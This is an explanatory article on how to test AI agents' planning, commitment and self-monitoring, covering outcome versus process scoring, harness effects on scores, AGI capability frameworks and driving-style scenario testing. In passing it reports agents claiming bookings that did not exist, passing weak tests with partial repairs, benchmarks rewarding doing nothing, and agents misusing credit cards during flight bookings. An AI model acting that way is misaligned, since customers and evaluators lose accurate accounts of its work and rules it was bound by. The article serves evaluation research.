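# Testing planning, commitment and self-monitoring in AI agents

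## Why a success rate does not show what an agent can do

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by observing an environment and acting on it over several steps. For example, an agent might search for flights, compare prices, pay for a ticket and write to the customer, whereas a chatbot only answers a question. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies use agents to fix software, handle customer-service requests and operate websites.

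An agent's work depends on planning, commitment and self-monitoring, which giving a single answer hardly requires. Planning is choosing a sequence of future actions that would reach a goal. Commitment is keeping to a chosen course, or to a promise made to someone else, until there is good reason to stop. Self-monitoring is keeping track of one's own progress, confidence and errors while working. The usual measure of an agent, the share of tasks it completes, does not separate these abilities.

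### How a benchmark scores a run

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, turns that text into actions. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, define the harness as everything around the model: its standing instructions, the tools it can call, the way results are returned to it, and the trimming of the conversation when it grows too long. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, the model outputs a request, such as a flight search, and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. This exchange continues until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run's trajectory is the full record of its observations and actions.

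A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, usually by the end result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may write that it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, also grades outcomes. A second language model plays an airline customer, and the agent talks to it while reading and editing a reservations database. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which borrows 50 airline tasks from τ-bench's successor, describes two conditions for passing. The database must end in exactly the state that a set of reference actions would produce, and the agent must have told the customer every required fact. A run that misses either condition scores zero. The success rate is the share of runs that pass, and *Evaluation and Benchmarking of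 LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a predominant measure of agent performance.

This kind of grading is easy to run and repeat, and it lets the agent work in its own way. But it can also reward an agent for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that quit immediately scored 38% on the original τ-bench airline tasks. In some of those tasks the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and a correct refusal leaves the database in the same state as doing nothing.

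### Four runs of one task

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a weekend in Copenhagen, flight and hotel, for at most €800. The cheapest suitable flight costs €310, the first flight in the search results costs €430, and an ordinary hotel room costs €450. At the end, the benchmark checks that the agent has booked one flight and one room on the right dates and within the budget.

An agent that plans well looks up both prices before it buys anything. It sees that the more expensive flight would leave too little money for a room, so it books the €310 flight and the €450 room and passes with a total of €760.

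A lucky agent buys the €430 flight before looking for a hotel, then finds a room for €350 because someone has just cancelled. It passes with a total cost of €780. Without that cancellation, the same bad plan would cost €880 and fail.

An agent can also fail after making a good plan. It checks flight and room prices, chooses the €310 flight and the €450 room, and books the room. Then it finds a more convenient flight for €390, books that instead, and spends €840 in total.

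The success rate over these four runs is 50%. In both the lucky success and the failure from a bad plan, the agent bought one half of the trip before checking the price of the other, but only one of these runs counts as a failure. The agent that overspent at the last moment had planned as well as the one that succeeded without luck. It needed to keep to its plan, or at least add up the total before paying, so practice at comparing prices would not help it.

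Repeating the task does not solve this problem. Testers often report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt passes three in a row about 42% of the time. This measures consistency, but good practice requires every attempt to start from a clean copy of the same environment. If that copy contains the €350 room, buying the flight first will work every time.

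### Outcome scores and process scores

An outcome score grades the end result, while a process score grades how the agent got there and so requires examining the trajectory. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores the process for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in which a repair passes if the project's tests pass. For each task, it merges several successful trajectories into a map of known good routes. It then scores other runs on how closely they follow such routes and on whether exploring, editing and checking come in a sensible order.

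Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) fell into the lowest band, which Sahoo and colleagues call Lucky Passes. In 42 of them the agent tried one thing after another until something worked, and in 41 it made a partial repair that the tests were too weak to catch. In 15 it found a valid but unusual solution, so "lucky" is slightly too broad a label. Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% of successes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. These rates describe an earlier generation of models, and stronger ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 have appeared since.

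Among the 679 failed runs, 54.9% stayed fairly close to a known good route. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as a reasonable strategy spoiled by a local error. Their method cannot show whether the agents abandoned their plans, because it compares each agent's actions with those of other agents and does not record what the agent intended.

Some failures are caused by faults in the benchmark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the τ-bench airline trajectories of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. They found mistakes or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average chance of passing five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search for faulty tasks began with those that almost no agent passed, so much of that increase would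 have occurred even if the tasks had been sound. The evidence that they were faulty comes from the manual check of each one.

One can reasonably argue that if the customer gets the trip within budget, it doesn't matter how the agent planned it. Anthropic advises testers to grade what an agent produced in preference to the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers had not thought of. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that only the trajectory shows whether the agent would still succeed if the setting changed slightly. Their reply seems right when the aim is to learn whether an agent can plan. But process scoring should still allow for valid approaches that the designers did not expect. For example, an agent that buys a refundable ticket before pricing hotels has departed from the textbook order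 without planning badly.

Evaluations are starting to check an agent's process as well as its outcome, but the change is uneven. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, reviewed 283 benchmarks and listed neglect of process as one of three main faults. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes benchmarks for tool-using agents as increasingly scoring the trajectory, and *CXBench* (2026) judges outcome and process separately and requires a pass on both for a success. Process checks can also show that an agent broke rules on the way to a success, for example by misusing credit cards, which Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found in flight-booking runs.

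### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The agent that took the €390 flight could have stayed within the budget, because it had already worked out how. Researchers call what a system can do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity. One soundly planned success is decent evidence of capability, but measuring propensity requires many runs in situations where the agent could act in more than one way.

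Ability and propensity also call for different mathematics. Test theory commonly models the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the sharpness of the transition, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model for propensities, because too little or too much of a propensity can cause failure. With θ now standing for the propensity, it multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the result so that success is near certain in the middle of the band between l and u. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15, but a reckless system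 tries for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10.

An agent can plausibly also fail by committing too little or too much to a plan. If it drops its plan at every new offer, it overspends, and if it never changes its plan, it keeps trying to book a cancelled flight.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge. Capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. According to *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), this gain appeared only for the habit of answering without knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. The battery in that paper covers 28 propensities. Conscientiousness is probably the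 closest of these to keeping to a plan, and there is no separate scale for commitment.

### Testing a model or testing a system

Now suppose the harness prints a running total after every purchase. An agent that stays within the budget may succeed because of that total. Mohammadi and colleagues compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions. Published scores often identify only the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro: 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another.

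A gap like that needs a control, because an agent's score also varies between identical runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench in one run and 0.867 in an identical rerun. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses and, as a control, repeated runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result of a median of 13% of tasks, and the median was also 13% when the same harness was run again. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model to run in all three harnesses, passed between 36 and 38 tasks whichever harness it used.

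Some pairings of model and harness did affect the score. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that scores also depended on the pairing in scientific work. No general correction would convert a system's score into a score for its model.

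Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put numbers on the consequence using 22 agent benchmarks. Their coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how far a ranking would hold up under new test conditions. For complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, it lay between 0.935 and 0.994 depending on the benchmark. For the underlying models it lay between 0.148 and 0.841. The formula for models explains why longer tests help so little:

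reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t·h))

Here M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, H is the same for harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. The numbers of tasks and harnesses are t and h. Adding tasks does not change H/h. With the harnesses in the data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient by at most 0.097.

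Part of this instability may come from faulty grading. Nine of the 22 benchmarks come from Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that a 13-point gap between two harnesses on that leaderboard's airline tasks came from runs that had never been graded. Once those runs were graded, the two harnesses tied.

### What a taxonomy of competencies adds

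In testing, a competency is a behaviour together with the conditions in which an agent must show it and the criterion for passing. Romero and colleagues avoid the word because readers outside psychology easily confuse it with capability. A taxonomy organises competencies into a list, and its most immediate use is to show what a benchmark has left out. For example, a set of booking tasks, however large, does not test commitment if none of the tasks includes a tempting offer.

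Testers can also use the list to write tests. For "keeps to a sound plan when an attractive alternative appears", a tester can vary how attractive the alternative is, when it appears and how much has already been spent. The tester should also include cases where changing the plan is correct, such as when a flight is cancelled. Anthropic learned the value of including both kinds of case when it built tests of web search, because testing only for searches that should happen can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

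Finally, classifying failures by type can distinguish agents that have similar pass rates. When Sahoo and colleagues sorted their Lucky Passes by type, Claude Opus 4.6 had a disproportionate share of short repairs that it never checked, and GPT-4.1 accounted for most of the successes by repeated trial and error. Opus 4.6 would therefore benefit from better checking, and GPT-4.1 from better planning.

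Automated driving has the most developed tests of this kind because its failures can kill people and the most dangerous situations are too rare on ordinary roads for test driving alone to cover. Engineers therefore describe those situations one by one and stage them in simulators and on test tracks.

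## Where the competencies come from and how they are defined

Before testing planning or commitment, testers have to decide what a good agent would do in the test. They draw their lists of competencies from research on human cognition, theories of rational action, and records of how real agents have failed.

### Three sources of categories

Psychologists have spent more than a century designing tests that separate one mental ability from another, and they know how people score on them. Testers of AI agents who borrow these categories can adapt existing tasks and compare the agents' scores with people's. But categories made for people leave out problems that only software has, such as losing the record of a customer's budget when a program trims the start of the conversation.

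Theories of rational agents describe what an agent should do, given its goals and what it knows, so they are most useful for deciding what counts as a pass. For example, belief-desire-intention theory, a standard account of commitment in AI, covers when an agent should give up an intention. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) applies Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality to language-model agents. Simon's theory allows for limited time and information, so a plan can be sound even if a longer search would have found a better one. Theories like these give little idea of which mistakes are common or how hard a task is.

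A list of competencies based on records of failed runs stays close to real work, but it goes out of date as models improve and cannot include failures that nobody has seen yet. Testers who look only at failed runs also miss bad plans that happened to work.

Many lists mix these sources. Upreti and colleagues begin with four parts of typical agent software: control flow, memory, tools and planning. They add metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, which they argue most agent software lacks. They compare their categories with failure taxonomies such as AgentErrorBench, which sorts errors under memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations, and treat the overlap as support. This support is probably weaker than it looks, because the failures come from agents built from much the same parts.

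### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, sets out a detailed list of ten faculties drawn from human cognition. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system with the full range of human mental abilities. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. The paper describes what a system can accomplish but leaves open how it does so, so the same list can apply to a person or to a language model in a harness.

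Executive functions are the abilities that direct thought and action towards a goal. They have six parts, which the Copenhagen booking task can illustrate.

| Executive function | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal setting and maintenance | Setting goals and keeping them in force | Still working to the €800 limit after twenty searches |
| Planning | Forming a sequence of future actions to reach a goal | Pricing the flight and the hotel before buying either |
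| Inhibitory control | Holding back a habitual response in favour of one that suits the goal | Not buying the first flight in the results |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching between tasks or ways of thinking | Looking at trains when every flight is full |
| Conflict resolution | Managing conflicting information, goals or responses | Deciding what to do when two sites show different prices for one room |
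| Working memory | Manipulating information in the service of a goal | Adding up the cost of flight and room |

Metacognition has three parts. Metacognitive knowledge is what a system knows about its own abilities, limits and habits. Monitoring is keeping track of how its work is going, which includes estimating how likely an answer is to be right and noticing errors. Control is using that knowledge to change what it does. An agent might know that it often misreads dates, notice that a return date looks wrong, and reopen the calendar to fix it.

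Burnell and colleagues propose measuring the faculties in three stages. In the first, testers run the system on a broad set of tasks, each designed to test a specific ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and they should vary in difficulty and format. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

Next, people do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

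Finally, testers draw up a profile showing what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 80% of people at reasoning but only 30% at metacognition. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. The true share is higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it is surely well below half.

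The protocol applies to the whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. They still prefer testing the whole system because developers often don't disclose how their systems work, and a bare model's score would not measure how the product performs.

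The paper profiles three hypothetical systems but gives no scores for real ones, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. To get them built, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, including metacognition and executive functions. The blogger zxsimon was one of the winners on executive functions, according to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, and zxsimon's team had also entered a test of metacognition.

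### Where commitment went

Planning and self-monitoring are easy to find in this framework, but commitment has no entry of its own. Its parts are spread across at least three places. To keep to its plan, an agent has to hold on to the goal (goal maintenance) and resist tempting alternatives (inhibitory control). It may also have to remember to do something later, such as adding up the total before it pays. Burnell and colleagues call this prospective memory and list it under memory, so it belongs to a different faculty from the other two. Keeping a promise to a customer presumably also draws on social cognition, where the nearest entries are cooperation and following social norms.

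Upreti and colleagues also split commitment, with sticking to a plan under planning and consistency in one's commitments under memory.

Commitment probably needs its own entry even if tests cover all its parts, because separate scores are unlikely to add up to a measure of the whole. An agent may remember its budget when a tester asks and resist distractions in a short game, yet drop a sound plan on the fortieth step of a real job. Commitment is also partly a propensity, and Burnell and colleagues leave propensities out of their taxonomy, though they call them critical for decisions about deployment.

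### Planning as one per cent of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from patterns in test scores. It has ten domains, each worth 10% of a total score.

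Planning is one of five abilities under "on-the-spot reasoning" and counts for 1% of the total. The sample question is about a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. London has direct flights to both other cities, but there are none between Bucharest and Reykjavik. The stays add up to 16 days, so the two travel days must each count towards two cities. The answer is Reykjavik, then London, then Bucharest.

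This tests whether a system can form a plan, but not whether it would carry the plan out, because the task ends with the written answer. The closest thing to revising a plan is adaptation, also worth 1%, which Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person works out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and the examiner then changes the rule without warning. GPT-5 earned the point for planning and none for adaptation, but much stronger models have appeared since.

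Self-monitoring has no entry. The closest entry is avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), which is worth 4% and comes under memory retrieval. That score would not distinguish an agent that rarely makes mistakes from one that makes them but catches them.

A system that could not plan at all could therefore still score 99% overall. This is partly because Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth. They warn that the total can hide a critical weakness and recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the scheme still treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory would get nine points for speed, even though it could retain nothing new between sessions.

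Another gap matters more for agents. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. An agent may find its own mistake when asked to check, yet never check when it works alone. A test of self-monitoring has to specify whether it measures checking on request or checking unprompted.

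### An agent's model of the world and of itself

Research on autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and factory robots, starts from an agent that must keep working with little supervision. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides what such an agent must track into the World (everything outside the agent, including roads, other agents and rules) and the Self (its own hardware, software and knowledge).

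In this design, one module deals with the World. It predicts how the situation could develop, makes a plan, carries out the plan's first action, observes the result, and repeats the cycle. Another module monitors the Self against a list of operating conditions. If a car's battery falls below 15%, for instance, this module lists possible remedies, such as driving to either of two charging stations or returning to base, then picks one and passes it to the first module as a new goal.

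The division helps explain failures that look alike from outside. An agent might miss a deadline because it misjudged the traffic, or because it did not know that its map was years out of date. Upreti and colleagues similarly separate an agent's self-model, which covers its capabilities, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty, from its models of the task and the environment. They judge that current language-model agents have only fragments of a self-model.

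Much of what Sifakis includes under the Self is closer to a system health check than to an agent checking its own work. Battery charge, sensor faults and free memory are easy to measure, unlike the chance that a plan is mistaken. He also includes an agent's recognition of its own limitations, and considers conditions of that type the most challenging.

Sifakis also distinguishes invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, which hold all the time, from transient goals, such as parking, which an agent pursues until it achieves or abandons them. In the booking task, staying under €800 is invariant and buying the flight is transient. Because the agent replans after every action, its steps may change while its goals persist. So a test of commitment should check whether the agent had good reason to change its steps and still respected its invariant goals, rather than penalise every change.

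### Working definitions

The accounts above mostly describe behaviours. Adding conditions and a criterion for passing turns them into definitions that a tester can use. These definitions divide commitment into an agent keeping to its own plan and keeping a promise, and they separate self-monitoring from acting on what it finds.

| Competency | Behaviour | Conditions | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
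| Planning | The agent chooses a sequence of actions that would reach the goal | An early step limits later ones, and the agent can get the relevant facts before taking it | The sequence would work in most of the situations that were likely, given what the agent knew or could easily find out |
| Commitment to a plan | The agent keeps to its course until it succeeds or until the course becomes impossible or not worth pursuing | The agent has recorded a plan. Some runs then contain a temptation, and others a good reason to change | The agent resists the temptation and responds to the good reason |
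| Commitment to another party | The agent does what it promised | Other work comes between the promise and the time to keep it, and nobody reminds the agent | The agent keeps the promise or gives warning in time that it cannot |
| Self-monitoring | The agent tracks its confidence, progress and errors | Tasks range from easy to impossible, some runs contain a planted error, and nobody tells the agent to check | The agent's confidence matches its success rate, and it notices the errors |
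| Metacognitive control | The agent changes what it does because of what it noticed | The agent can check, ask for help or stop | The agent does so when a mistake would probably cost more than the precaution |

For commitment to a plan, a single pass rate would be misleading. If half the runs contain a temptation and half a good reason to change, an agent that never changes its plan passes 50% of them, and so does one that always does. A better score is the difference between two rates:

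commitment score = (rate of changing with good reason) − (rate of changing under temptation)

Both of those agents score 0, and a perfect agent scores 1. An agent that changes its plan after 90% of cancellations and 30% of tempting offers scores 0.6.

The agent must record its plan because otherwise a tester can't tell whether it abandoned a plan or never had one. But asking for a written plan may itself make the agent behave better, so testers should also run the task without asking for one and compare the results.

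### Three hard cases

**An agent reaches the goal by chance.** The lucky agent in the Copenhagen example bought its flight first and then needed a room for at most €370. If such a room is available one day in ten, the plan had a 10% chance of working, so the agent fails on planning. A tester can show this by rerunning the task with different room prices. Upreti and colleagues use the term "capability overstatement" for cases where the benchmark score passes but the score for the underlying criterion does not. An unlucky agent can still pass on planning, for example if it chooses a room well but the room sells out seconds before it books. Buying the flight first might be the better plan if cheap rooms were available nine days in ten and the flight was about to sell out. The verdict depends on the odds that the agent could have known, so the tester has to fix them in advance.

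**An agent drops its plan after new information.** If the airline cancels the €310 flight, the agent should change its plan. It should not switch to the more convenient flight at €390, because that breaks the budget. With a convenient flight at €330, the total would be €780, and the customer never asked for the cheapest trip, so either choice is defensible and the case makes a poor test item.

Upreti and colleagues also propose inserting different types of error into tool results to see whether the agent responds differently to each. An agent should correct and resend a badly formatted request, but it needs a different plan if the tool cannot book a certain airline. An agent that starts again after every error is not responding to the information in the errors, though it may look flexible.

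**An agent says it is unsure and goes ahead.** Suppose an agent reports that it is 80% confident that a non-refundable €310 ticket is for the right weekend, then buys it. If such estimates are usually accurate, its self-monitoring is good. Whether going ahead was a mistake depends on the cost. With confidence p, a loss L if the agent is wrong, and a cost c for a check that would reveal the error, checking is worthwhile when

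(1 − p) × L > c

Here the expected loss is 0.2 × €310 = €62, and rereading the customer's message takes almost no effort. The agent therefore fails on metacognitive control. Upreti and colleagues, following a model from psychology, call this pattern monitoring without control. For a hotel room with free cancellation, the loss L would be close to zero, and the same agent could reasonably carry on. An agent that attaches "I'm not sure" to everything fails earlier, at self-monitoring, because its doubts don't distinguish likely errors from correct answers.

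### Whether human categories fit AI systems

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call for tests made specifically for AI. They compare giving human tests to language models with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse. They argue that psychologists design and calibrate a test for a particular population, and that its scores may mean something else outside that population. The trait being tested may also make sense only for people.

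Their central requirement is measurement invariance. If X is a set of test answers, ξ the trait behind them, g a group of test-takers and F the distribution of answers, then

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Test-takers with the same level of the trait should produce the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If this does not hold between people and language models, equal scores do not show equal ability.

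Sühr and colleagues show that a personality score can easily mislead, because a model can look typically human without responding to the content of any question. Questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5 and word some items in reverse. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on normal items and 2 on reversed ones, so with equal numbers of each it averages 3. That falls within the range of averages in one human reference sample, 2.89 to 3.66.

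Psychologists often identify abilities by finding groups of tests on which the same people do well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that when this method is applied to language models, the main "ability" it reveals is often just model size. Kearns built an alternative that separates size from ability, and it fitted the data better. This suggests that researchers can derive categories from AI systems' own results, though the data came from question-answering benchmarks, not from agents at work.

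Burnell and colleagues already accept much of the objection. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will not matter for AI systems and that AI systems will have abilities people lack. They present the framework as a practical starting point that they expect to revise, and say it describes what a system does without assuming that the system works like a brain. Hendrycks and colleagues defend their own use of human categories by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence.

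These replies justify using human psychology to decide what to test, but not interpreting an AI system's score as if it were a person's. A card-sorting score may help predict how a person copes with change because researchers have compared such scores with people's behaviour elsewhere. They need to make a separate comparison for agents. Burnell and colleagues themselves call for more evidence on how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

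The objection applies less to the working definitions, because they refer to actions and their consequences. An agent that spends €840 when the budget is €800 has failed the customer, whether or not it has anything like human self-control. But the objection applies again when a tester treats success at booking trips as evidence of a general ability to keep to plans. That claim needs results from other kinds of task, with the conditions and criteria worked out again for each.

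## How driving tests turn a competency into scenarios

Engineers who test automated cars start from a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it may drive. One car's ODD might be motorways in any weather except snow, at up to 110 km/h. The ODD doesn't specify what the car has to do in those conditions, such as how it should change lanes in rain. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, list 21 competencies that cover such behaviour and give a method for turning each one into test scenarios. They present the list as an illustration that others could draw up differently.

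### Maneuver, behaviour and competency

Shinde and colleagues describe driving at three levels. A maneuver is a single physical action, such as braking or steering left. A behaviour is an action with a goal, such as changing lanes to get round an obstacle. A competency adds conditions and criteria, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds.

A car can pass or fail only on a competency. A test of maneuvers would show that the brakes and steering work, but not that the car uses them at the right moment. A competency such as "changes lanes" is still too vague, because a car that changes lanes well on a dry, empty road may do so badly in rain.

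The criteria come under four headings: safety, compliance with rules and customs, comfort, and efficiency. These often conflict. A car that waits for a very large gap is safe but may miss its exit.

### Describing the conditions in six layers

Testers need a standard way to describe the conditions so that they can vary them systematically. The most widely used one comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on automated motorway driving. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cities.

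| Layer | Contents | Example for a lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | Three lanes, each 3.6 m wide |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails | A guardrail beside the left lane |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Roadworks, temporary markings | Cones that close the left lane |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals | A car moving into the centre lane |
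| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy roads | Rain at night |
| 6. Digital information | Traffic-light states, messages between vehicles | A radio warning about the roadworks |

Assigning things to layers takes some care. A falling tree belongs to layer 4, but once it lies across the road it belongs to layer 3. A traffic light's post is in layer 1, and its current colour is in layer 6. Earlier versions of the model put signs and markings in layer 2, and Shinde and colleagues still do. Two teams that both vary "layer 2" may therefore be changing different things.

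Separate layers let a tester keep the road and traffic the same and change only the weather. If the car then fails, the weather is the likely cause.

Scholtes and colleagues leave goals, values and norms out of their description because they want it to cover only what anyone could physically observe. It includes a broken-down truck in the left lane, but not the car's goal of reaching an exit two kilometres ahead. The tester has to add the goal separately, as part of the behaviour.

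Shinde and colleagues use the layers to separate three settings: highways, cities and hubs (depots where vehicles queue and dock). They then sort the competencies by whether they mainly involve speed, steering or both.

| Setting | Mainly speed | Mainly steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Obeying speed limits; keeping a following distance; emergency braking | Keeping in lane; responding to a vehicle that cuts in | Changing lanes; merging; responding to emergency vehicles |
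| City | Obeying traffic signals; obeying stop signs; giving way; obeying speed zones | Avoiding pedestrians and cyclists; making protected turns | Turning left across oncoming traffic; negotiating intersections |
| Hub | Queueing; controlling speed when docking | Aligning with a bay; staying inside the site boundary | Entering the staging area and docking |

The layers show why a depot needs different tests from a motorway. For example, a depot has its own rules and assigns bays by digital message. But the layers do not determine which behaviours to test. That choice seems to rest on industry standards and engineering judgement, so another team could start from the same layers and produce a different list of 21 behaviours.

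### The specification of a lane change

Shinde and colleagues describe every competency with the same five fields. For a lane change on a highway, they fill them in as follows.

| Field | Lane change |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The route or an obstacle requires a move to the next lane |
| Entry and exit | *Entry:* the gap in the next lane is large enough, and the road layout and signs allow the change. *Exit:* the car is centred in the new lane, its sideways acceleration is within the comfort limit, and it no longer has to respond to traffic in the old lane |
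| What the car must detect | Vehicles in the next lane, how soon they would reach the car, and their turn signals |
| Metrics | Whether the car strays out of its new lane, accelerates too sharply sideways, or accepts too small a gap |
| Sensitivity to conditions | Rain, darkness and fog raise the minimum gap. Lane width affects how sharply the car may steer, and speed limits the time available |

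An outside tester can measure all three lane-change metrics without access to the car's software. Testing other competencies requires more access. For example, to check whether a car has detected that it crossed a depot's boundary, the tester needs the car's internal data.

One measure of the gap is time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. If a car in the next lane is 30 m behind and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds. Shinde and colleagues leave the minimum time to collision as a symbol, τ, because the right value depends on the vehicle and the conditions.

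The exit field covers only a completed lane change. If the gap closes when the car is halfway across, the car may need to go back, but the specification has no criterion for when it should. Shinde and colleagues mention elsewhere that abandoning a maneuver unnecessarily reduces efficiency. To test whether a car gives up a plan for good reason, a tester would have to add a second exit.

### Crossing competencies with conditions

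The next step combines each behaviour with many sets of conditions. If b is a behaviour and ω is one choice of conditions from all six layers, the scenario family is

S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω

The symbol ⊗ stands for placing the behaviour in those conditions, not for a calculation. The conditions affect the pass mark as well as the situation, because bad weather raises some of the thresholds.

In the worked example, the car is in the left lane of a three-lane highway at night, in rain, on a slippery road. An obstacle ahead forces it to move to the centre lane, but another vehicle is moving into that lane with a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Rain and darkness raise the minimum time to collision by an illustrative 20%, so if the minimum were 2.5 seconds on a dry day, it would now be 3 seconds. To pass the test, the car must keep to the new minimum, keep its sideways acceleration within the limit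 for a slippery road, and be properly centred within three seconds of finishing the lane change.

The car has to wait at first because 1.5 seconds is well below the minimum. The criteria don't specify how to score a car that brakes behind the obstacle and stays there, which is safe but doesn't complete the lane change. A tester should decide in advance how long the car may wait. Otherwise, an overcautious car and a sensible one could get the same result.

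### From a description in words to a test that runs

Shinde and colleagues call this example a concrete scenario, but it gives no speeds or starting positions, so two testers could stage it differently. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail in scenarios.

A functional scenario is a description in words that experts can discuss and check for dangers. One example is a car following a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway.

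A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range. For example, the lanes might be 3.5 to 3.75 m wide and the curve radius 600 to 900 m. The scenario can also include rules that connect the quantities, so "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the road is greater than the car's.

A concrete scenario has one value from each range, for example 3.6 m and 700 m, with the truck 50 m ahead. Simulators and test tracks can run only concrete scenarios. A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so testers must choose which concrete scenarios to run for each logical scenario.

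*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria, so even a concrete scenario needs those criteria to become a test. The same drive in the curve could test following distance, lane keeping or comfort, depending on what the tester measures.

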